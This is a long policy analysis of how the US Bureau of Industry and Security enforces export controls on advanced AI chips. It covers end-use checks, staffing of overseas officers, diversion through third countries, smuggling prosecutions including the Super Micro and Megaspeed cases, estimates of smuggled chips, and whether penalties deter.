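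The inspector general's 2024 audit found that licensing officers had done enough to reduce the risk of improper approvals for China. Auditors examined 76 of the 17,801 applications approved between October 2017 and September 2022 and found none that broke the regulations, according to *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China*. If the sample was random, the true error rate could have been as high as about 4%, or roughly 700 licenses. The audit is decent evidence that officers followed the rules of the time, but it does not show whether those rules allowed too much, which is what BIS's current leaders and the earlier critics mainly dispute.

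The H200 approvals raise doubts about more recent reviews. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026) describes a visit by New York Times reporters to the listed Beijing address of New Matrix, a company that BIS had approved to assemble servers with the chips. They found an empty office with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had no record of it. Corporate records linked its owners to a private equity fund that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts who examined the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund.

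New Matrix was the second approved company with no visible presence at its address, after Maginfra, which analysts link to the blacklisted server maker Inspur. An empty office does not prove diversion, since a company can work elsewhere. But a reviewer can check the address and the owners' records without special access to a data center. BIS told the Times that it carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. It also pointed to its penalties and new enforcement officers, but these reveal little about how it had checked New Matrix.

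Even a thorough review can lose its value if the conditions it produces are later removed. GAO reported that Defense officials identified seven licenses from which they said BIS had removed conditions the departments had agreed on in the Operating Committee. These cases had already been through the dispute process, so officials had spent extra time settling the terms. Reviewers told GAO that writing such conditions takes considerable effort and that the conditions are critical to managing the risks of a sale.

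BIS said that the conditions for three licenses only repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and that those for two others concerned items or uses not in the application. It said it had ultimately imposed conditions on the remaining two. BIS relied on a 2014 memo on standard license terms, but Defense officials said the memo was outdated and did not allow BIS to act alone.

BIS may well have been right that some of the conditions were redundant, since a license covers only the transaction described in the application. But a separate condition can still be useful if it states exactly what the buyer may not do, and the department that asked for it should have had a chance to explain this. Seven licenses are too few to show how common the practice was, and GAO does not say how many others lost conditions in the same way.

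## Checking how exported chips are used

A license condition is useful only if officials can find out whether the buyer has complied with it. For dual-use goods, they rely mainly on end-use checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. In 2024 it completed just over 1,440 in 60 countries, according to its *Export Enforcement* review of that year. The number of checks rose by more than a quarter while the bureau as a whole was losing staff.

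Only 54 of the 1,840 checks came before BIS decided on a license, or roughly one for every 565 applications it processed. The other 1,786 came after shipment. More early visits would be worthwhile for AI chips, because only a check before the sale can stop the export. An officer with no technical knowledge of chips could still notice an empty office like the one at New Matrix's address.

BIS does not give the number of checks on AI chips in its annual report. It could probably count them, since its records include the items' control codes, but its counts by subject are not always consistent. BIS reported 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in fiscal 2022 and 2023, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). For the same two years, the 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General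 found 676 checks that BIS had recorded as mainly about Russia or Belarus. BIS may have used a broader definition for the larger figure.

### Choosing a shipment

Suppose BIS approves the sale of 100 servers to the Malaysian data center, and they arrive in spring 2027. For anyone to visit, an export compliance specialist must first pick this shipment from everything else BIS regulates.

The inspector general interviewed the eight specialists who chose the Russia-related checks. They searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked them in spreadsheets, because BIS's case system could not import shipping data or flag risky transactions. One specialist looked at shipments 12 months old, another at shipments up to five years old. Most specialists did not mention using BIS's targeting guide, and one was unfamiliar with it. None had made a formal risk assessment or kept records of the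 analysis behind their choices, so BIS cannot tell whether it checked the riskiest shipments.

AI servers should be easier to find than the goods in that audit, which included common electronic parts. Few companies make advanced AI chips, the orders are large, and sales to Malaysia now usually need a license that states the quantity. Servers are harder to find when no license is required, because BIS may have no record of the shipment. If an assembler in Asia ships servers straight to a buyer in India, for example, there may be neither a license file nor an American customs declaration. The age of a shipment also matters more for chips than for many other goods, since an operator may have replaced five-year-old servers for ordinary commercial reasons.

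After a supervisor approves the choice, the specialist asks the exporter for documents such as the license and its conditions, the invoice, and a description or photographs of the goods. BIS does not require specialists to get these documents before the visit. For servers, the most useful document would be the manufacturer's list of chip serial numbers, because a list from the data center only lets the officer compare the operator's equipment with the operator's own records.

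### The visit

Under BIS's guidelines in the early 2000s, officials had to check whether the goods were on site, whether the whole shipment was accounted for, and whether the buyer was using it as the license stated. They also had to note evasive answers.

In January 2004, GAO published a review of how well this worked. Its staff read the reports on 428 post-shipment checks from fiscal 2000 to 2002 in eight countries of concern, including China, India and Russia. They also surveyed agents who had made checks, accompanied a team in Russia, and spoke to 25 companies that had received visits. Commerce approved 7,680 licenses for countries of concern in those years, so it checked about 6% of them.

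Officials rated 82% of the 428 checks favorable, but in 62 of those cases nobody had seen the item. In 104 checks, officials visited the importer's office instead of the company using the goods, and rated 57 of these favorable. One Russian importer had bought thermal cameras for demonstrations, and all but one were elsewhere when the agents arrived. The agents accepted the company's account of where the cameras were and how it was using them.

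Nine of the 25 companies said US officials had not asked about license conditions, and only five had a copy of the conditions. These companies were not a random sample, so the proportions are a rough guide at best. The trip report figures are stronger evidence because GAO read the reports on all 428 checks.

About two thirds of the agents who answered GAO's survey found license conditions on digital computers easy to assess, but about three quarters had more difficulty with information systems, including software. Checking AI chips involves both hardware and software. An officer can count servers without much training, and a rack of servers is harder to move than a camera. To judge what the servers are doing, however, the officer needs to understand the software and customer records.

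Better preparation helps inspectors. In 2003, Commerce gave a team of engineers a day's training on chipmaking tools before they inspected such equipment in China, and the team could determine that the buyer had followed its license conditions. Commerce generally accepted GAO's recommendations but argued that GAO had overestimated how much compliance depends on the checks.

An officer's findings also have to reach the supervisor who decides the rating, and a supervisor who sees only a summary has to trust the officer's judgment. The inspector general examined 157 files from 2022 and 2023 and found that 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's case system. Specialists later provided documents for 79 of these but could not find even the trip report for seven. The sample included every check with a bad result but only 25 favorable ones, so the share among all checks could differ.

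### After a bad result

The Senate subcommittee reported that after an unfavorable rating, BIS sends agents to the American exporter to find out what it knew about the buyer. If the exporter did not know it was breaking the rules, BIS may just explain what happened and warn the exporter to be more careful, although BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew.

Of the 676 Russia-related checks, 38 ended with an unfavorable rating and 94 with an unverified one. Specialists had failed to open the required investigative lead for seven of the 38. They were also supposed to put the companies behind the 94 unverified checks on BIS's internal watch list within days, so that any new license application would get extra attention:

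| When the company went on the watch list | Unverified checks |
|---|---|
| On time | 26 |
| 60 to 180 days after the check closed | 20 |
| 180 to 365 days | 10 |
| More than 365 days | 23 |
| Never | 15 |

The longest delay was 706 days, and specialists made 19 of these additions only after the auditors asked. BIS put companies on the public Unverified List after eight of the 94 checks. In one case, a company that was supposed to receive goods in Hong Kong had no location there and did not answer BIS's request. The officer recommended listing it, but BIS did not. BIS blamed staff turnover for that omission. It blamed the gaps in the watch list on the heavy workload from the Russia sanctions.

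Those explanations are plausible, but adding a name to an internal list takes far less work than arranging and making a visit, so BIS had already done most of the work of each check when it failed to use the result. The inspector general had found similar problems before. *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check Performance* (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2020) identified 27 checks with recorded results that BIS had not closed, two of them on exports from 2010 and 2011. The time limit for prosecuting a violation is generally five years. BIS agreed to write proper procedures, but the guides it produced covered only how to enter data.

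BIS defends its record by noting that almost 20% of the Russia-related checks had a result other than favorable. This shows that the specialists were finding suspicious companies, but fewer than 6% of the checks found signs of a violation, and most of the rest of that 20% were inconclusive. Neither percentage estimates the overall rate of diversion, because specialists deliberately choose risky shipments.

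An unfavorable rating can start an enforcement case but does not resolve it. In GAO's 2004 review, though, Commerce officials said that no closed case had begun with a post-shipment check.

### Eleven officers abroad

Officers posted abroad made about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security has eleven such positions, plus an analyst in Ottawa, according to its *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*.

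| Post | Officers | Countries BIS lists under the post |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 | China, South Korea |
| Frankfurt | 2 | EU members, Switzerland |
| Dubai | 1 | United Arab Emirates, Israel, Malta |
| Helsinki | 1 | None listed |
| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Istanbul | 1 | Turkey |
| New Delhi | 1 | India, Pakistan |
| Singapore | 1 | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| Taipei | 1 | None listed |

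These are the countries whose trade rules each post explains to exporters, so the officers probably cover more countries than this. Around 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security had seven officers, it said they covered 43 countries, or about six each.

If eleven officers made 88% of the 1,840 checks, each averaged about 147 a year, or roughly three a week. The officers also brief local companies and work with foreign governments. Three checks a week is feasible for visits to small distributors, but an officer who spends a week at one large data center has to drop about three other checks. The Singapore officer also covers Malaysia, and both countries are among the five where BIS added license requirements for AI chips in November 2026.

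Brazil is also one of the five, but BIS lists it among the countries that no export control office covers. Sentinel teams, which are pairs of special agents from the United States, visit these countries and usually make 25 to 30 checks in a week. In 2024, BIS told the Senate subcommittee that it could visit a country outside the officers' territories only every two to three years. The teams had no budget line of their own.

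This arrangement left gaps when Russia began buying through third countries. Four American chipmakers' combined exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021, but BIS made only five Russia-related checks there in fiscal 2022 and 2023. It made none in Georgia, where the same companies' exports had also risen. BIS officials told the subcommittee they would make significantly more checks if they could hire more officers.

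The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called its overseas staff "far too few" in its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* and asked for 18 more officers. At the 2025 pace, 29 officers could make more than 4,200 checks a year. New officers would probably start more slowly, and Congress gave BIS less than the agency requested.

It is unclear how many checks would be enough. The inspector general criticized BIS for checking less than 1% of all exported items, but BIS reasonably replied that most American exports are outside its authority or pose little risk. The inspector general also recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that a target would make staff rush. The concern is legitimate, since Sentinel teams already average five or six visits a day. But BIS already sets targets in its annual performance plan, and Congress once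 made checks mandatory for certain supercomputers. For AI chips, BIS could instead set a target for the share of licensed chips that an officer has seen, which would not reward quick visits to small companies.

### When the host government refuses

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS activities conducted outside the United States*, officials may investigate abroad but should follow the host country's laws as far as possible. In practice they need the host country's cooperation, which GAO found varied widely in 2003. Hong Kong and Russia did not require advance notice of checks, although some Russian government bodies wanted it. India had refused access to some sites, but that May it opened every site American agents asked to see. China required Commerce to follow set procedures and limited the number of checks each year. A Chinese official told GAO that a new arrangement, still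 under negotiation, would make more kinds of goods eligible for checks.

Delays were still enough of a problem in 2022 for BIS to introduce penalties. On October 7, the day it issued its first controls on advanced AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a possible reason for adding a company to the Entity List. According to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*, a memo from Matthew Axelrod, then head of Export Enforcement, set the deadlines. If the government has not allowed a check within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS generally starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it moves to add the company to the Entity List.

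The first step already hurts the company, because exporters cannot use license exceptions to ship to a company on the Unverified List and need a signed statement from it even for controlled goods that require no license. BIS is therefore punishing a company for something its government did, in the hope that the company will press the government to cooperate.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List* (2022) reported that BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the list that day, including the memory chipmaker YMTC. BIS also removed nine. For companies already on the list, the second 60 days started immediately, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. BIS later removed 27 more parties after verifying them, which suggests that the threat led to some cooperation.

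The policy has limits. If BIS asked to visit a data center on March 1, the second deadline might not pass until June 29, and the operator could move every server in that time. A government that limits the number of checks may also never trigger the deadlines if BIS requests only as many as it expects to be allowed. The second penalty also depends on BIS being willing to use it. During the long halt in new listings, a Chinese ministry had less reason to fear the consequences of delaying a check, and having more officers would not have changed that.

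Consent also does not guarantee a good inspection. According to the Senate subcommittee, a former BIS official told House committee staff that the bureau had only one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there.

### Blue Lantern and arms exports

The State Department licenses commercial arms exports and checks them through a program called Blue Lantern, which began in 1990. The department makes a few hundred checks a year, considerably fewer than BIS. Staff at American embassies do most of them alongside their other duties. Like BIS, they can visit a buyer before or after the department issues a license, and they depend on local cooperation.

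State has some advantages. Many arms go to armies and police forces, which are easier to identify than the owners of a private data center. For especially sensitive weapons, the foreign buyer must sign a certificate promising not to resell them, and State can require the buyer's government to sign as well. A government that breaks that promise puts its future purchases at risk.

State also publishes more about its results, including breakdowns by region and the reasons for unfavorable findings. Its failure rate is not directly comparable with BIS's, because State can count a Blue Lantern check as unfavorable when a company refuses to cooperate or officials cannot confirm delivery, cases that BIS would often call unverified.

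The Defense Department separately monitors weapons that the US government sells to other governments. Officials inventory some of the most sensitive ones, such as shoulder-fired missiles, by serial number. BIS could do the same for AI chips, but a large data center has too many for an officer to inspect each one.

### A data center with 10,000 chips

Suppose an officer visits a data center in Malaysia that should have 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 servers. The officer can confirm that the building exists, that the company operates there, and that it has enough power and cooling for that many chips. A site this size would use well over ten megawatts when busy, so the officer can tell from electricity bills if the building is largely empty. The officer could not tell from the bills that 5% of the chips are missing, because power use varies by more than that with the workload.

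To find a 5% loss, the officer can pick serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's list and ask to see those chips. If 500 of the 10,000 are missing, each pick has a 95% chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that all *n* picks do so is about 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, this has to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The officer therefore has to check 59 chips. An exact calculation, which allows for the officer never picking the same chip twice, also gives 59. Smaller losses take much more work to find:

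| Chips missing | Share of the total | Chips to check for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 59 |
| 100 | 1% | 294 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,588 |

If all 59 chips are present, the officer has good evidence that fewer than 500 are missing, but not that all 10,000 are there. An operator who had sold 100 chips would pass this test about 55% of the time.

The 59 chips will probably be in 57 or 58 different servers, spread across the building. If it takes ten minutes to find and open each server and read the number, the job takes nearly ten hours. Opening eight servers and checking all eight chips in each would be quicker, but less likely to reveal missing chips. A thief would probably take whole servers, so the eight chips in a server are likely to be present or missing together. The officer would then have checked 64 chips but made only eight independent picks, and would miss a 5% loss about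 two times in three.

The operator could also display the serial numbers on a screen within minutes, but the officer would then have to trust the operator's software. Reading labels on the outside of the servers is only slightly better, since someone can copy a label or remove the chips behind it. For a reliable count, the officer needs to choose which servers to check and see inside them, preferably with an engineer.

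Even a perfect count shows only how many chips were at the site on the day of the visit. BIS often has to tell the company or its government about a visit in advance, which gives a dishonest operator time to borrow servers from another site. After the officer leaves, the operator can truck servers to another data center and run them there if it has suitable power and cooling. Data centers also move equipment for repairs and upgrades, so a truck full of servers is not suspicious in itself.

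Remote location checks could cover some of the time between visits. Without them, BIS has to return unannounced or rely on the operator's reports. In a country that Sentinel teams visit every two or three years, servers removed the week after an inspection could be used elsewhere for much of their useful lives before the next inspection.

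## Diversion through third countries

Servers exported to Malaysia may run in China for a year before an export control officer discovers that they are missing. Diversion usually leaves evidence before then, but no single company or government sees all of it.

### Where officials could notice it

Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants the 100 servers from California and expects BIS to refuse a license. A business partner registers a company in Kuala Lumpur, which orders the servers and claims they are for its own data center. A few weeks after delivery, it sells them to a trading firm in Hong Kong, and a truck takes them across the border to Shenzhen. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so the sale to the trading firm already breaks the law.

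| Stage | What might look wrong | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A new company with no data center, or payment from an unrelated firm | The seller and the banks |
| Export filing | A freight company named as the user, or an address that many buyers share | US customs, if the goods leave from the United States |
| Intermediary | Servers still in their boxes weeks after delivery | The freight company, the warehouse owner or a visiting officer |
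| Resale | An operator selling new equipment it said it needed | Local customs and banks |
| Final site | A request for support from the wrong country | The manufacturer |

The best time to stop the scheme is when the buyer places the order, because nothing has shipped yet and the seller can ask for a lease, an electricity contract and bank references. But a seller that looks too closely can lose the sale. BIS gave chip exporters guidance on preventing diversion in May 2025, but at this stage it can mostly just penalize sellers that don't check their buyers.

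Officials can search the export filing more easily. In fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security recorded 705 detentions and 232 seizures across all kinds of goods. But a false filing is hard to spot when its details are consistent. The company in Kuala Lumpur exists, its address is real, and its name is the same on every form.

At the resale stage, Malaysian customs officers might see servers leaving for Hong Kong but have no reason to tell BIS. The manufacturer may discover the diversion first, if a technician in Shenzhen asks for a spare part and gives the serial number of a server sold in Kuala Lumpur. Insiders can also report a scheme at any stage. Police in Singapore began investigating AI server exports after an anonymous tip-off, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026).

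### Western electronics in Russia

The largest recent test of these defenses began in 2022, when the United States and its allies cut Russia off from most advanced electronics after the invasion of Ukraine. Direct sales collapsed, and Western chips started to reach Russia through other countries. Hong Kong had thousands of small trading companies and a government that enforces UN sanctions but not those of individual countries. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates kept their transport and banking links with Russia. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods that cleared customs there could continue to Russia by truck with few further checks.

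In 2024, three people pleaded guilty in New York over a scheme in which they used two Brooklyn companies to buy electronics from American manufacturers and distributors. They sent more than $7 million of parts, in what looked like routine sales of cheap components, to firms in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the United Arab Emirates, which forwarded the parts to Russia.

Many of these parts had never needed a license for most destinations, so sellers had little practice asking who would use them. The allies' joint list of 50 priority goods addressed this by identifying goods by the six-digit customs codes that almost every country uses, instead of American control codes. A bank in Istanbul or a customs officer in Almaty could apply the list without knowing the EAR. Analysts could also compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports, and look for sudden jumps in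 trade with Russia's neighbors.

Researchers had unusually good evidence in this case. Data companies sell Russian customs records that often name the manufacturer and the supplier, and Ukrainian investigators could read the markings on chips in missile wreckage. No similar evidence exists for AI servers in China. Investigators can't recover chips from servers hidden in data centers, and the customs code for those servers also covers ordinary computers.

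The controls had a measurable effect, but a smaller one than the governments imposing them had hoped. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), by researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics and their colleagues, found that Russia's imports of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below their level before the restrictions. But Bank of Finland economists reported in 2025 that the price of controlled goods sold from China to Russia rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, while the price of the same goods sold elsewhere rose 9%.

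Together, the two figures suggest that the quantity of goods fell more than their value. If the 87% price increase had applied to everything in the Kyiv study, a 10% drop in spending would mean that Russia received about half as many goods (0.90 ÷ 1.87 ≈ 0.48). That estimate overstates the controls' effect, because the price figure runs a year later and covers only sales from China. Even so, the trade figures in dollars probably understate how much the controls reduced Russia's supply of parts, though Russia still built missiles.

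In 2024, the Senate investigations subcommittee examined why American chips kept reaching Russia. Its inquiry covered AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, the four chipmakers whose exports to Armenia had jumped. The subcommittee criticized them for doing too little to audit their distributors and to trace chips that had turned up in Russia. It also faulted BIS for relying heavily on companies to police themselves. The manufacturers replied that they had stopped selling to Russia and could not follow every cheap chip through several resellers. They are right about the difficulty of tracing chips that cost a few dollars, but a company can still ask why a distributor's sales in Armenia have multiplied.

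Some of the effective pressure came from outside BIS. In December 2023 the White House threatened sanctions on foreign banks that financed Russia's military industry, and banks in Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates began to delay or refuse Russian payments. A bank that needs dollars has more to lose than a trading company does. BIS tried something similar on a small scale in June 2024, when it put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List so that new companies at those addresses would face the same restrictions. The following month, a New York Times investigation that Warren cites traced part of the flow to a single Hong Kong address.

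More staff would have helped BIS visit Armenia and Georgia, where it made very few checks. But more staff could not have made a five-dollar microcontroller traceable or decided how hard the United States should press Turkey, a NATO ally.

### Criminal cases over AI chips

AI chips ought to be easier to control than the parts in a Russian missile. Each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and using them in bulk requires a building with a large power supply. A diversion scheme worth a billion dollars has to move thousands of heavy servers.

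In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, a California manufacturer, to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Liaw co-founded Super Micro and was an executive and board member. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

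The $2.5 billion covers what the main intermediary bought in 2024 and 2025. When the Justice Department announced the charges, it said that at least $510 million of servers had gone to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators filled a site with thousands of non-working dummy servers to satisfy people who came to check. If that is true, an inspector could have discovered the fraud by opening a few boxes, but not by counting them and reading the labels.

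The charges also suggest a weakness at the order stage. BIS relies on the manufacturer to question its customers, but prosecutors say that someone senior at the manufacturer was helping the customer.

US prosecutors have also won at least one conviction. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their destination. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.

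Singapore's prosecutors have charged people with lying to suppliers rather than with breaking American export controls. Chua reports charges against three companies in the Aperia Group, a fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, and four individuals. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, Aperia's managers told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Early investigations showed that servers went on to Malaysia. Police have seized or frozen about S$56 million of assets, including a house worth S$55 million. Alkhatib (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that the group's chief executive faces 11 charges and allegedly used more than S$38 million of the proceeds to buy a house.

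In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, a company director, with 41 offenses. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) gives the number of servers as 917 and describes the offenses as consenting to fraud by false representation, while CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes them as consenting to money laundering by two companies.

Singapore's approach makes end-user statements useful in a way that BIS could not have achieved by itself. Giving Dell a false statement is a crime in Singapore wherever the servers end up, so prosecutors there do not have to prove that the servers reached China or that American law applies. BIS often cannot check a statement when the buyer signs it, but prosecutors can later use it to help convict the buyer if the seller asked a precise question and kept the answer.

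| Case | Goods | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million of Nvidia chips | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Liaw and two others, New York | $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers | Indictment, March 2026 |
| Aperia Group and Luxuriate Your Life, Singapore | Servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus | Charges since February 2025 |
| Company director, Singapore | 917 servers | 41 charges, November 2026 |
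| Megaspeed, Singapore | Nvidia chips | No public charges by December 1, 2026 |

Across all AI chip cases, US prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations since January 2025, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

### The Megaspeed inquiry

Neither the United States nor Singapore has publicly charged Megaspeed, the data center company that BIS blacklisted in November 2026. BIS opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Justice and Commerce.

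In May 2025, at least four months and perhaps more than a year after the inquiry began, BIS asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. BIS agents and Singaporean police made the site visit together in June, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

The events that followed are disputed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarizes a New York Times account based mainly on unnamed officials. Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators in August 2025, saying Under Secretary Kessler had given permission to contact them. The investigators declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case by the book. Later that year, Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request.

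Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, presents the lawyer's intervention and the halt together in a way that suggests one caused the other. The Times account offers a more ordinary explanation for the pause, since prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand back from a criminal case. Democrats in Congress are looking into whether the lawyer's contact influenced the probe, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Commerce says it acted properly.

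The pause is a less convincing explanation for the slow blacklisting, because an Entity List entry requires far less proof than a conviction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that "Commerce has the pen". BIS had found the suspect and inspected its premises, so a lack of staff is unlikely to explain the delay.

Cooperation between the two governments was also poor. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received little. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's home ministry made this complaint public on November 12, 2026. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Singapore's police had found no offense but had warned Megaspeed's chief executive and barred her from returning while they continued to investigate.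 Singapore could question people and search premises under its own law, but it needed American evidence to know what to look for.

Both sides have since tried to fix this. Singapore is working with Washington on a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that several new US trade agreements commit foreign governments to align their export controls and coordinate on enforcement. Officials have to carry out these commitments, but BIS's office for working with allies had lost all its staff by spring 2026. Warren asked BIS in July whether it was restricting its employees' routine discussions with trading partners.

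The United States treats transit countries differently. BIS published a rule giving the United Arab Emirates more favorable treatment four months before it added license requirements for Singapore and Malaysia, according to Miller & Chevalier. Warren says the change gave G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, access to advanced chips without a license. BIS says its agreement with the Emirates sets strong security conditions. Those conditions may protect better than a license for each sale, but only if someone checks that they are met. Each exempted sale also leaves BIS with one fewer application to search.

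### Estimates of smuggled chips

Nobody has an official count of the AI chips that reach China illegally. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist inferred these figures from press reports and other public evidence, which is too limited to support a narrower range.

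The Financial Times used a narrower method, relying on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. In July 2025 it reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that April. At about $60,000 a chip, roughly the price its reporters found for a new model, $1 billion would buy 17,000 chips, or about 67,000 a year at the same pace. This is a minimum, because the reporters could count only the sales they found.

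The criminal cases allow another rough check. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 chips. The 917 servers in the Singapore case would hold another 7,300 chips, and the $160 million in the Texas case would buy about 4,300 at the same price per chip. The total is roughly 79,000 chips over about two years.

| Basis | Period | Approximate number of chips |
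|---|---|---|
| CNAS study | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 |
| Financial Times, converted from dollars | Three months of 2025 | At least 17,000 |
| Three criminal cases, converted from dollars and servers | Late 2023 to 2025 | 79,000, if the charges are true and every server reached China |

The last row could be too high, because two of the three cases are unproven, the Singapore and Super Micro cases might involve some of the same servers, and some servers may have stayed in Southeast Asia. It could also be far too low as a measure of all smuggling, since it leaves out every scheme that investigators missed. If the charges hold up, the bottom of the CNAS range looks implausible, because 10,000 chips a year would be only 20,000 over two years, well below the total for the three cases. The median of 140,000 a year still looks reasonable, although it would mean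 that investigators caught a little over a quarter of two years' smuggling in these three cases, which would be a high share.

These numbers give a sense of proportion, but they are not directly comparable with China's total computing power, because chips differ in speed and the estimates leave out the computing power that Chinese companies legally rent abroad. By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of about 880,000 H200-class chips to China, more than six times CNAS's median estimate of chips smuggled in one year, though China's own limits have kept most of them out.

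### Penalties and deterrence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites its penalties as proof that it has restored deterrence. They rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which it calls an 18-fold increase, though the rounded figures give a factor of 20. The joint statement on Megaspeed describes this as an increase "over the Biden administration", which is misleading because 2024 was an unusually low year. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to a $300 million penalty for sales to Huawei, nearly as much as all of BIS's penalties in 2025.

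A single company also accounts for most of the rise in civil penalties. BIS imposed $108 million in 2025, of which Cadence owed $95 million. Without Cadence, the total would have been about $13 million, up from $10 million the year before. The 52 other administrative actions in fiscal 2025 averaged about $250,000 each.

The 2026 total will be large too, because Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed in February to pay $252 million. After the US government put one of its customers on the Entity List, the company moved some assembly and testing to South Korea, then shipped the machines to that customer without a license. According to Miller & Chevalier, its compliance staff had decided that the machines were no longer American by using a test from customs law that is not in the EAR. The penalty was the legal maximum of twice the value of the sales, which implies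 sales of about $126 million.

A simple calculation helps to judge whether such a penalty deters. A seller who cares only about money will obey the rule if

p × f > g,

where *p* is the chance of paying a penalty, *f* is the penalty as a multiple of the sale, and *g* is the profit as a share of the sale. With the maximum penalty, *f* is 2. If smuggling earns a profit of 50%, the seller has to expect at least a 25% chance of paying. At a profit of 20%, a 10% chance is enough.

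Delay weakens the threat of a penalty. A seller who values money next year 10% less than money today will treat a penalty four years away as about two thirds of its size. The chance of a penalty needed to deter that seller would then rise from 25% to 38%. Actual delays are about that long. Cadence's illegal exports ran from 2015 to 2021, and it pleaded guilty in July 2025. Applied Materials shipped its machines in 2021 and 2022 and settled in February 2026. Bosch paid in June 2026 for breaking a rule from 2020. AI chips lose much of their value in four years, so the buyer would have had most of the benefit by the time a comparable case over chips ended.

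By the same calculation, large fines do little to deter a trading company set up for one deal. If the company's assets are worth a tenth of the sale, a fine can take no more than that, whatever the law allows. A 20% profit would exceed the penalty even if the company were certain to be fined. Prison is a stronger threat, but only to people American police or a cooperative government can arrest.

Fines work best on manufacturers, which have money and reputations to lose, and staff who read about other companies' penalties. Manufacturers are rarely the smugglers, but fines still help because a manufacturer that fears one will question its distributors more closely. The Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch cases probably gave many companies a reason to hire compliance staff. None involved AI chips passing through a chain of resellers, so they are weak evidence that fines deter chip smugglers.

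### What a rise in cases means

Indictments in BIS cases rose 45% in 2025, from 112 to 162. BIS presents this as better enforcement, but more crime would have the same effect:

indictments = violations × share that leads to an indictment.

Suppose there were 1,120 violations in 2024 and prosecutors brought charges in 10% of them, or 112. The number charged could then have risen to 162 because prosecutors charged about 14.5% of the same number of violations, or because violations grew to 1,620 and prosecutors still charged 10%. The published figures are consistent with either explanation or a mix of both.

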